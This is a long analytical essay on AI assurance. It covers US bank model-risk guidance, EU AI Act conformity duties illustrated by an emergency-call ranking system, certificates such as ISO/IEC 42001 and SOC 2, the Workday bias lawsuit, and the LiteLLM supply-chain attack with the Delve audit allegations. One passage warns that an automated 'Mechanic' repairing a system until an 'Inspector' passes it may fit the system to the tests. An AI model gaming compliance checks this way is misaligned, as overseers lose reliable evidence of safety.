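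On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, in a joint revision with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old guidance, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge, and challengers should still have expertise, enough independence and the standing to bring about change. But it is looser in several ways. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act against breaches of the law and unsafe practices.

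The regulators also now consider the rigour of a validation more important than where the validators sit in the organisation. This is reasonable, because a separate department of timid or poorly qualified validators achieves little. But rigour is harder for an outsider to check than an organisation chart, because judging it means redoing some of the work.

The new guidance does not cover AI agents or generative AI, which produces text or other content. The accompanying bulletin, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), calls them "novel and rapidly evolving". The fraud system would still be covered because it only produces a score, but a chatbot that advises customers on loans would not. Banks are supposed to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems through their own risk management. An article in American Banker objected that this left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI,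 especially agents, for themselves.

By June, regulators were asking banks about their use of AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. On 4 November, the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework is aimed mainly at generative AI and agents. "Super intelligence" is the agency's new term for AI, following an executive order, and doesn't imply that a system is smarter than people.

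The OCC's framework (2026) puts assessing the consequences of failure under "Risk", compliance under "Control", and testing, internal audit and independent challenge under "Assurance". The OCC suggests stronger controls and more independent validation where a failure would do more damage, even if the technology is simple. For example, a basic agent that can make payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework creates no enforceable standards for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in its summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

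Banks are a better precedent for how to organise challenges to a model than for which risks those challenges should cover. The 2011 guidance gave financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation as examples of what could go wrong. The 2026 guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Validators could follow either version carefully and still miss harm to customers that costs the bank little, and a risk register can omit the same kind of harm.

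### Shared evidence and separate decisions

The bank's four teams have good reason to work from the same evidence. If each ran its own test, they would copy customers' payment records four times and then argue about why their results differed. The 2026 bank guidance likewise says that internal audit generally shouldn't repeat the validators' work, but should check whether it was rigorous. The IIA wants internal audit and management to coordinate to avoid duplication and gaps.

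Schuett gives less weight to the savings. Two teams doing similar work can catch what one would miss, and Schuett would rather have too much coverage of catastrophic risks than too little. Teams that rely on the same evidence can also make the same mistakes, for example if all 100,000 test payments came from the spring. Internal audit could guard against this by drawing its own sample of, say, 1,000 genuine payments from December. The report predicts that the system will block about ten of them. If it blocks 40, all four teams have to reconsider their answers.

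The case for separation is strongest when it comes to the decisions themselves. People who built a system are poorly placed to judge whether its test was fair, and whether a harm is acceptable is a different question from whether it is legal. One arrangement is to share the report but require two signatures before launch:

| | Legal conformity | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The head of compliance | The executive in charge of payments, after a written opinion from the head of risk |
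| What they sign | "The system meets every requirement on the attached list" | "The system will block about 9,350 genuine payments a month, and I accept the harm this will do" |
| Evidence | The legal file, including the test report | The same test report, with an estimate of who will suffer and how badly |
| When it lapses | When the law or the system changes | When the system changes, or blocks more than 12,000 genuine payments in a month |

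The bank can launch only with both signatures. Suppose the head of compliance signs, but the head of risk points out that many of the blocked payments will be rent due on the first of the month, and that the bank's helpline closes at six. The bank could keep the helpline open all night without changing the legal file. Or suppose the system might block fewer genuine payments if it used customers' nationality. The payments executive might accept the lower risk, while the head of compliance refuses to sign because using nationality would be unlawful discrimination.

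The payments executive signs for the risk because the first line remains responsible for managing it. That executive's bonus may depend on the launch, so if the head of risk objects, the board should see the objection before the system goes live. Giving the head of compliance a veto changes that role too, because Schuett places legal and compliance staff in the second line only if they advise without deciding. Internal audit should therefore examine the compliance sign-off as it would any other management decision.

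Separate signatures take more time, and they can become a formality, as the independent adviser's signature did on the Nimrod safety case. The board can check for this by looking at how often either person has refused to sign or asked for changes. If the payments executive has accepted the risk of all 60 systems so far without asking for changes, the board should read a few of the files to see whether the systems were good enough to justify that.

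### Evidence that these arrangements reduce harm

There is very little evidence on whether the three lines model helps organisations reduce risk to an acceptable level. Schuett looked for high-quality studies on this and in 2022 found none. The closest research concerned internal audit. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. But the survey measured perceived risk, and managers may want to believe that their audit achieved something. Other studies found that internal audit strengthens controls and helps to prevent and detect fraud, which protects the company more directly than the public.

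Past scandals at organisations that used the model are only weak evidence against it, because those organisations may have applied it badly. Its popularity is equally weak evidence in its favour, since companies may keep it out of habit. The US regulators attributed both versions of their bank validation guidance to experience and feedback from the industry, and their letters cite no study comparing harm at banks with and without independent validators. None of this research tested separate signatures for legality and risk.

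A large company could probably run a randomised trial of organisational changes, although Schuett suggests that evidence is scarce partly because such trials aren't feasible. A bank with 40 AI systems could randomly choose 20 that need both signatures in the first year, then compare complaints, wrongly blocked payments and compensation across the two groups. Serious harm might be too rare to show a difference in a year. The same executives would probably be responsible for systems in both groups, so they might become more cautious with the other 20 too. But the bank would at least learn how often the second signature changed a decision.

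## Showing conformity with the EU AI Act

Somebody has to list the requirements for a system before a head of compliance can sign that it meets them all. For an ambulance service in an EU country, the longest part of that list would probably come from the AI Act. Most of the Act's duties for such a system fall on the software company, as provider, and fewer fall on the ambulance service, as deployer.

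The Act regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring, and the next covers high-risk uses. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke shows the changes in a redline, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

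### Classification and dates

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 5(d) covers systems intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls" or to set priorities for dispatching help (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). A system that ranks ambulance calls closely matches this description. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, the point also covers triage systems for emergency patients. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a separate section on emergency calls.

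Article 6 contains an exception for systems that have a listed use but pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work for a human decision. The software company probably couldn't rely on this exception, even though the dispatcher has the final say, because its ranking determines which callers she looks at first. A provider that relies on the exception has to document its reasoning before launch and register the system.

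The high-risk rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026), and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027). The new dates are in the Official Journal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The legislators postponed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities. The European Commission had proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support, but the final text has fixed dates, so the rules will start even if the standards aren't ready.

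If the company sells its first copy before 2 December 2027, only the Act's bans apply to that model until its design changes significantly, and new customers can keep buying it in the meantime. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. A company that launched in November 2027 could therefore supply a public ambulance service for more than two and a half years before it had to comply. It would also have a reason to delay any major redesign, even one that would help the system detect more strokes.

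### What the software company has to do

Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system itself. Most of them appear in *Chapter III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the 2024 text.

| Article | Requirement | For the ambulance system |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | Identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and reduce them until what remains is acceptable | Consider the stroke that makes a caller sound drunk |
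| 10. Data | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and examine it for bias | Include calls through interpreters |
| 11. Technical documentation | Before launch, write a file showing how the system meets the requirements, then keep it current | Describe the design, the data, the tests and the known limits |
| 12. Logs | Make the system record events automatically | Store each ranking with its time and model version |
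| 13. Instructions | Tell the deployer what the system can and can't do | State the accuracy, and which callers it ranks less well |
| 14. Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Let dispatchers move a call, and warn them about relying on the ranking too much |
| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each | Cope with an incomplete form or a broken link |

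The European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out a version of the usual risk management cycle. The company has to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It also has to choose its metrics and thresholds before testing the system.

But Article 9 covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. If the service needs two nurses on New Year's Eve and has only one on duty, the shortage is outside the company's risk assessment, even though callers may depend on that nurse to catch the system's errors.

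Article 14 mentions automation bias by name and requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, since the doctors in Pakistan who scored lower with flawed AI advice had all taken a course on evaluating such advice critically. The Act doesn't require dispatchers to catch any particular share of the system's errors.

Article 17 concerns the company rather than the product. It requires a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for matters such as design, testing, data, record-keeping and incident reports, with assigned responsibilities. One procedure might require engineers to run last month's calls through an update before releasing it. Smaller companies can meet some of these duties in a simplified way and use a shorter form for the technical documentation.

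### No permitted number of missed calls

The Act doesn't limit how many emergencies the system may miss. Under Article 9, the company has to reduce the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, until it "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges or by what criterion. In practice the company judges whether the risk is acceptable, because it carries out the risk management.

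Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, and its instructions for use must declare that level and the accuracy metrics, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The Act's explanatory text, on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* page, links the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

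Suppose one company declares that its system ranks 97% of life-threatening calls correctly, and a competitor declares 90%. At a service with 2,000 such calls a year, the first system would misrank 60 and the second 200. Both declarations could be honest, and the Act sets no minimum accuracy figure that would rule out the second system. An authority could object to it, but would have to argue successfully that 90% isn't appropriate when a competitor achieves 97%.

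The choice of accuracy metric matters as much as the level of accuracy, because a system can be highly accurate across all calls and still miss emergencies. A company that declared only overall accuracy would struggle to show that the metric was relevant, but a busy buyer might not ask it to.

The EU AI Act sets no maximum error rate, for good reasons. The same articles apply to exam scoring, CV sorting and emergency calls, and no single rate would suit all of them. A limit that was demanding in 2024 could also be far too lenient by 2027. The ambulance service therefore can't look up whether 60 is too many, so it has to set its own limit and write it into its contract.

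### Internal control and notified bodies

Once the system and its documentation are ready, the company has to carry out a conformity assessment. The Act has two procedures of its own.

The first procedure is internal control, set out in Annex VI. The company does all the checking, and no outsider takes part or approves the result. The company verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 and examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements. It then confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after launch match the documentation.

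The second procedure involves a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess conformity. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes its work. The body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation, with full access to the training and test data where relevant. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it has to run adequate tests itself. It can examine the trained model, including its parameters, only after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. The body then issues a certificate or gives detailed reasons for refusing one, and afterwards carries out periodic audits.

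A notified body might notice that none of the ambulance system's test calls used an interpreter, and test the system on some that did. Under internal control, the company has to notice the gap itself.

The European Commission's *Article 43* page and the amended text determine which route a system takes:

| System | Route |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider chooses internal control or a notified body |
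| Biometric systems where such standards are missing or the provider has applied only some of them | Notified body |
| All other Annex III uses, including emergency calls, hiring and credit scoring | Internal control |
| AI covered by product laws in Section A of Annex I, such as the medical-device rules | The procedure in the product law, with the AI requirements added |
| Systems in both Annex III and Section A | The procedure in the product law |

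The last row could matter to the ambulance service. Software that ranks patients may count as a medical device, depending on what its maker intends it for. If it does, the company follows the medical-device procedure, which often involves a notified body. Two systems that do nearly the same job could therefore face different levels of scrutiny.

After the assessment, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the system's compliance. It adds the CE marking, which is digital for software. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark, so a buyer who sees no number knows the company did its own assessment. The company also registers itself and the system in an EU database before launch. According to *Chapter VIII*, a guide to that part of the Act, the database is public, and certain public authorities that deploy AI systems must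 also register.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Changes that a continuously learning system makes after launch don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment.

### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard could specify how the company should measure accuracy or how many calls it should test. If the company followed a standard that the EU has cited, it would also gain a presumption of conformity, which authorities could still rebut with evidence. A company may meet the requirements in another way, but then it has to explain why its method is good enough.

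The harmonised standards are behind schedule. In July 2026, the legislators cited the standards' "delayed availability" as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. They also told the Commission to request further standards to help companies comply with the AI Act and the product laws together. Where suitable standards don't exist, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity. Other technical documents don't have this legal effect, including a 2026 specification for continuous auditing from the European standards body ETSI, which is not a harmonised standard.

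Researchers have pointed out that the standards have much to settle. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15's provisions on those two subjects. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* calls for further guidance to keep the Act's safeguards effective as the technology changes.

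If there is no standard, a notified body has to assess a biometric system, but the company would still do its own assessment of the ambulance system. It would have to work out alone what "appropriate" means, with little guidance and possibly little outside checking.

### What the ambulance service has to do

Under Article 26, the service must follow the company's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data suit the system's purpose. The service is responsible, for example, if it introduces a form that turns "can't breathe" into a code that wasn't in the model's training data.

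Deployers also have to tell people when an Annex III system helps to make decisions about them. The Act doesn't specify how to do this when someone calls emergency services because their father has stopped breathing. A recorded announcement would delay the call, so the service might put a notice on its website instead, without knowing whether a regulator would accept it.

Before first using the system, public bodies and private organisations that provide public services have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. For the ambulance service, this means describing:

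- how, how often and for how long it will use the system
- which groups the system may affect, such as deaf callers or those who need an interpreter
- how the system could harm them
- who will oversee it
- what the service will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

The service sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but doesn't need its approval. Under the Omnibus, a deployer can reuse relevant parts of the data-protection impact assessment required by EU privacy law, and the Commission's AI Office must produce a template questionnaire. Reuse saves copying, but a privacy assessment can cover in detail who may listen to a recording without covering whether the ambulance came in time.

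The emergency-number association EENA says the Act aims to keep control over AI and prompt reflection rather than set rigid rules. Its *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* tells emergency organisations they will have to review some of their practices. The impact assessment is an example of this approach, because the service has to consider the harm but the Act sets no limit on it.

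### Monitoring and serious incidents

Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as people use it. The ambulance service or the hospital usually holds the data that matter most, such as what the hospital found, so the company needs an agreement to get them. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules start. An earlier version of the Act would have made the template binding, but the Omnibus made it voluntary so that companies could adapt their plans.

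If the service has reason to think the system presents a risk, it has to suspend use and tell the company and the authority. It also has to report any serious incident to the company immediately. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health.

Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX* contains the rules for reporting incidents. The company must notify the authority as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. It must do so within 15 days of when it or the service becomes aware of the incident, or within ten days in the case of a death. It can send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

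Accepting a residual risk doesn't appear to remove the duty to report. In its risk register, the ambulance service predicts 12 missed emergencies a year and about one death. If that death happens, it is probably still a serious incident, even though the service predicted it. But the time limit for reporting starts only when someone becomes aware of the incident. If nobody compares the rankings with the hospital's findings, a woman can die after waiting too long without anyone noticing that the ranking may have contributed.

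### Compliant systems that present a risk

Suppose the company has met every requirement and the service has followed every instruction. A year later, paramedics report that the system often mistakes strokes for drunkenness, and an investigation finds that ten people a year die or become disabled as a result. Article 82 applies to cases like this, which would not arise if compliance guaranteed safety.

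Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 82* page, the market surveillance authority evaluates the AI system and consults the national body responsible for fundamental rights. If the authority finds that the system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, it must require the responsible operator to remove that risk, and may set a deadline. The correction must cover every affected system on the EU market. The Commission then reviews the national measures and decides whether they are justified.

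Article 82 refers to "all appropriate measures" without listing them. An authority might require the company to retrain the model on stroke calls, or to stop the system from placing anyone with slurred speech near the bottom of the list. If neither worked, the authority could presumably stop the service from using the ranking at all.

The authority can't demand that the system never miss a call, because no system could do that. The Act takes the term "product presenting a risk" from the EU's general law on market surveillance, where it means a danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the intended purpose. The authority therefore has to answer much the same question that the company answered under Article 9, and it can disagree. The company may have judged ten deaths or disabilities acceptable because call handlers alone would have missed more emergencies. The authority could reply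 that a simple rule about slurred speech would prevent most of those ten.

This power depends on somebody noticing the harm and an authority having the staff to investigate it. According to a consultant's article, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026), the Commission's list of national contacts still showed several member states without a designated authority in September 2026. The grace period for older systems may also weaken the power. Read literally, it exempts their operators from everything in the Act except the bans, so Article 82 wouldn't apply to them.

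### Generative AI and automatic compliance checks

Suppose the company adds a language model that talks to callers while they wait. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, argue that the legislators wrote Articles 8 to 15 for systems that make predictions, and that seven problems arise when providers apply them to systems that generate text:

| Article | Problem with generative AI |
|---|---|
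| 9 | New prompts or reference documents change its behaviour without clearly triggering a new assessment |
| 9 | It may develop abilities that nobody foresaw before training |
| 10 | The same input can produce different outputs |
| 10 | Bias can lie in tone or emphasis, with no yes-or-no decision to measure |
| 11 | The documents it searches can change daily and affect its answers much as training data would |
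| 14 | An agent can act before a person has time to intervene |
| 15 | It has no fixed set of possible answers against which to measure accuracy |

Paul and Nandy's example of the first problem is an advisory chatbot whose operators rebuilt its document collection every week. After three rebuilds in six weeks, its rate of made-up answers on a fixed set of 500 questions had risen from 3.2% to 7.1%, and nobody had reassessed the chatbot. They say such changes don't count as substantial modifications because the model itself stays the same. That is debatable, because the Act's definition depends on whether an unplanned change affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, and a doubled error rate might well affect compliance.

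They propose 43 automatic checks that run before and after a system goes live. Where the Act requires an "appropriate" level, the provider has to declare a number and explain it. For robustness, meaning how well the system withstands attempts to mislead it, the required pass rate is

required rate = max(floor, claimed rate − tolerated drop)

The claimed rate comes from the provider's own documentation, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, eventually, a harmonised standard. The same formula applies to accuracy at the ambulance service. Suppose the company claims to rank 97% of life-threatening calls correctly and tolerates a drop of two percentage points, to 95%. If the floor is the 96% that call handlers manage alone, the required rate is 96%, or 80 missed calls a year. A company that claimed only 90% would still have to reach 96%. Without a floor, it could pass at 88% and miss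 240 calls. Most of the protection for callers therefore comes from the floor, which the Act doesn't set.

In a trial on the chatbot, the automatic checks found all eight problems a manual audit had found, and took 18 hours of labour instead of 72. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing the failures the software flagged. On a second system, which wrote marketing copy, the checks matched all four of the auditors' findings. Two systems are a small sample, and this agreement shows only that the checks reproduce the auditors' reading of the Act.

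A declared number can still be ambiguous. The chatbot's staff reviewed 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, which Paul and Nandy call far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. If that means finding at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, the rule of three gives a sample of about 60, so 50 is only slightly too few. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, the staff would need to review nearly 400.

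*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) argues that AI systems are becoming too large and change too quickly for people to check by hand. It cites an estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of a system's cost. The paper sets design goals for a program in which an "Inspector" looks for breaches and a "Mechanic" edits the system's data, code or model to repair them, repeating until the Inspector finds none. It also specifies a benchmark for measuring how well such programs work.

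Marino and Lane treat a false finding of compliance as especially harmful, but their cycle could make such findings more likely. A Mechanic that keeps changing the system until it passes may fit it to the Inspector's tests, just as a software company can tune its product to test calls it has already seen. They also want the repaired system to be ready for use without a person testing it first. For a system that ranks emergency calls, an untested change is itself a hazard. Paul and Nandy are more cautious, and warn that a pass shows only that a system meets the criteria somebody wrote into the software.

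### Should providers certify themselves?

For most Annex III systems, the EU AI Act does not require anyone independent to examine the evidence before launch, although the CDEI considered independent third parties essential to compliance assurance. The company assessing the system also wants to sell it. It chooses the metric, sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the remaining risk. It could be a little too optimistic at each step and still produce complete documentation.

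The legislators explained this choice in Recital 125. They wanted to limit outside assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers had experience with product safety, while many of the listed uses carry different kinds of risk. Requiring notified bodies to assess every hiring tool and credit score could also create a long queue, and if each major update had to wait in that queue, a fix for misread strokes might reach callers months late. The company knows its system best, and its signed declaration makes it legally responsible. Breaches of the high-risk rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

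Using an outside assessor doesn't guarantee a careful check. The independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case signed it off without reading the manufacturer's reports. Providers can usually choose their own notified body, which gives that body a commercial reason to be lenient, although they can't apply to several at once and pick the most favourable assessment.

Self-assessment makes most sense when failures are easy to see, because customers and regulators can then correct a company that assessed its own product too leniently. A toaster's owner knows if it catches fire, but the family of a man whose ambulance came late seldom learns how the software ranked his call. Software that ranks emergency calls is therefore a good candidate for outside assessment, even if many of the other uses listed in the Act are not.

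The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to the other Annex III uses without a new law. Before doing so, it has to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Much of the evidence on harm will come from providers' own incident reports, so the Commission may hear least about the systems that most need checking. Without waiting for the Commission's decision, an ambulance service can refuse to buy a system until a tester it chooses has tried it on last year's calls.

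## What a certificate does and does not cover

Many buyers never test a supplier's AI system themselves. They ask for a certificate or look for a badge on the supplier's website. The badge alone is a poor guide, because two companies can display the same one even if auditors examined very different things at each.

Two documents come up often when companies buy AI systems. One is a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI. The other is a SOC 2 report, which follows rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A buyer can learn a lot from either by looking for six facts:

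| Fact | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 Type II report |
|---|---|---|
| Object: what did the auditor examine? | An organisation's arrangements for managing AI | Controls at a company that handles its customers' data |
| Scope: how much of it? | The activities, sites or products that the certificate names | The systems that the report describes, and up to five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy |
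| Criteria: against what? | The requirements in the standard | The AICPA's criteria for those subjects |
| Period: for how long? | Usually three years, with yearly visits | A stated stretch of the past, such as January to June |
| Issuer: who signed it? | A certification body | A licensed accounting firm |
| Who checks the issuer? | An accreditation body, if the issuer is accredited | State licensing boards and other accounting firms |

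A certificate's scope is easy to overlook. A company with twelve products can get a certificate for one of them and put the badge on a page that advertises all twelve.

Neither document certifies a product. A notified body's certificate under the EU AI Act does cover a particular AI system, but most high-risk systems won't need one.

### Management systems and controls

Workday, a personnel software company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, quotes the standard as setting requirements for an "Artificial Intelligence Management System". Such a system consists of the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. If a company requires a bias test before every release, an auditor would check that the rule exists, that engineers ran the tests, and that somebody read the results and acted on them. Staff may follow the procedure every time even if the company's limit for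 acceptable bias is far too loose.

SOC 2 is narrower and more detailed. A Type I report covers only the design of controls, and a Type II report also covers their operation. For example, a supplier might have a rule that employees lose access to customer data on the day they leave. For a Type I report, the auditor checks on a single date, such as 31 March, that the rule and the software behind it could work. For a Type II report, the auditor might also check 40 people who left between January and June and find that three kept their access for a week. The report lists those three cases, but the auditor may still give a favourable opinion overall. A buyer who asks only whether the supplier has a report won't learn about them.

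A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion, a description of the system, and the tests and their results, so it isn't strictly a certificate. The word "compliance" never appears in a SOC 2 examination, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, although suppliers often use it. The AICPA restricts the full report to readers who know enough about the system to understand it, so the public generally sees only the badge.

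### Workday's certificate and the lawsuit

On 12 June 2025, Workday (2025) announced that the assessor Schellman had certified its AI governance programme to ISO/IEC 42001. Coalfire, a cybersecurity firm, had attested that the programme was aligned with the NIST framework. Workday said this step "directly addresses any concerns" about how it identifies and reduces AI risks to human rights and safety. It also called the ISO certificate an "accreditation", a term that properly means the approval a certifier receives.

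A court had issued a different kind of certification four weeks earlier, on 16 May 2025, when Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California preliminarily certified a collective action over age discrimination, as Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025) explains. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software, and he says he was rejected every time. The order let him notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join. The claim rests on disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anybody intended it. Judge Lin found that the applicants had in common the question of whether there was a disparate impact, but she didn't decide the answer.

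In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective, and the plaintiffs want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November, Workday asked the court to refuse those classes and dissolve the age collective. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which draws on the filings.

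The certificate can be sound even if the plaintiffs are right, because the certificate and the lawsuit concern different things. Coalfire's managing principal praised Workday for explaining the design of its AI programme and documenting its practices. Neither the announcement nor Coalfire's remarks include a figure for how many older applicants passed the software's screening. "Alignment" with the NIST framework couldn't supply that figure either, since NIST lets each organisation choose how much risk to tolerate.

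Workday's auditors would also have struggled to measure outcomes from inside Workday. The company says its customers choose which features to switch on and how to configure them, and more than 11,500 organisations use its software. A feature that treats older people fairly at one employer could disadvantage them at another that asks for "recent graduates". To find out, someone would have to compare results by age at each employer. New York City requires such a comparison for some hiring tools, but by sex and by race or ethnicity rather than age.

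The lawsuit also doesn't show that the certificate is worthless. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is "no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted or screened them, and that employers made every decision. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged don't include it. The court has yet to assess these arguments.

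According to Bot Mutiny, Workday points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. This argument is weaker than it looks, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. Suppose an employer gets 1,000 applications from people over 40 and 1,000 from younger people, and invites 50 from each group to interview. It then switches on a tool, and invites 30 older and 70 younger applicants. The number of older applicants who miss out rises only from 950 to 970, so nearly all of them would report the same outcome either way, even though the tool has cut an older applicant's chance of an interview by 40%.

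### LiteLLM and Delve

No one in the Workday lawsuit needs to claim that the certificate involved is false. In the LiteLLM case, however, people questioned whether the audit itself was conducted honestly.

LiteLLM lets developers use more than 100 AI models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers put two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. According to the news site TechInformed, they were designed to steal passwords and keys from any computer that installed them. They stayed up for about 40 minutes. On one day a week later, PyPI counted roughly 3.5 million LiteLLM downloads. At that rate, 40 minutes would bring nearly 100,000 downloads, though many would have been of older, clean versions. The attack was discovered because a bug in the malware crashed machines. Mercor, a $10 billion start-up that supplies training data to AI companies, confirmed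 a breach through the same attack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

LiteLLM had said on its website that it was certified to SOC 2 Type 2 and to ISO 27001, the equivalent standard for information security. According to TechInformed, TechCrunch reported that a start-up called Delve had handled the certification work. Delve sold software that it promised would get companies through such audits in days. Five days before the attack on LiteLLM, an anonymous group of Delve's customers had published a long accusation against Delve.

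The group DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that Delve gave its clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions for them. One member described a public "trust page" that listed a full set of security measures before the company had done any work. During the sales talks, Delve cut the price of a SOC 2 package from $15,000 to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Spending the entire $6,000 on the penetration test would have paid the testers $30 an hour. The customer says it received only a vulnerability scan.

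The accusers also analysed leaked reports. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), nearly identical text appeared in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, and all 259 Type II reports had identical auditor's conclusions, down to a missing word. Shared wording is weak evidence by itself, since auditors normally use standard wording in their opinions. The allegation that some conclusions were written before the observation period had ended is much more serious, because an auditor cannot know the results of tests that have not yet been done.

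Delve denies the accusations. It says it doesn't conduct audits, that independent licensed auditors issue all final reports, and that customers may bring their own auditor. It describes what the group calls fake evidence as templates. Delve also accused the source of buying its product under false pretences and taking internal data. It offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests.

The start-up accelerator Y Combinator dropped Delve in early April, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). On 21 April, plaintiffs filed a class action in California that names Delve over "sham security audits", according to *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a blog post by WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software. No regulator appears to have announced an investigation of Delve, and the accusations remain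 unproven. LiteLLM hired another compliance-software company, Vanta, and looked for new auditors. It has since announced a new report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*.

### Would an honest audit have stopped the attack?

There is not enough evidence to blame the malware on the disputed certificate. The accusations against Delve don't establish that LiteLLM's own report was false, and an accurate report would not have ruled out the attack.

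The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran automatically on its own software before each release. Trivy's maintainer, Aqua Security, said someone had used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of the scanner on 19 March. LiteLLM's system picked one up, and five days later the attackers were publishing under LiteLLM's name. A Type II report for the previous July to December could have been completely accurate, but it would not have covered those five days.

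A careful audit might have made the attack less likely. According to TechInformed, LiteLLM named three weaknesses in its own process: it shared one build environment between tasks, kept long-lived release passwords there, and let the build fetch Trivy without specifying a fixed version. An auditor who asked how a stranger could publish a release might have noticed all three. But SOC 2 lets a company choose most of its own controls, and an auditor could reasonably have given LiteLLM credit just for running a security scanner.

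A buyer therefore has to check both that the auditor did the tests and that the tests are relevant to the harm the buyer fears. Replacing a dishonest auditor solves only the problem of tests that were never done.

### Who pays the auditor

Internal audit reports to the board, but a company hires and pays its outside auditor. The company may switch auditors the next year if the audit is too strict, while its customers, who didn't choose the auditor, suffer if the audit is too lenient.

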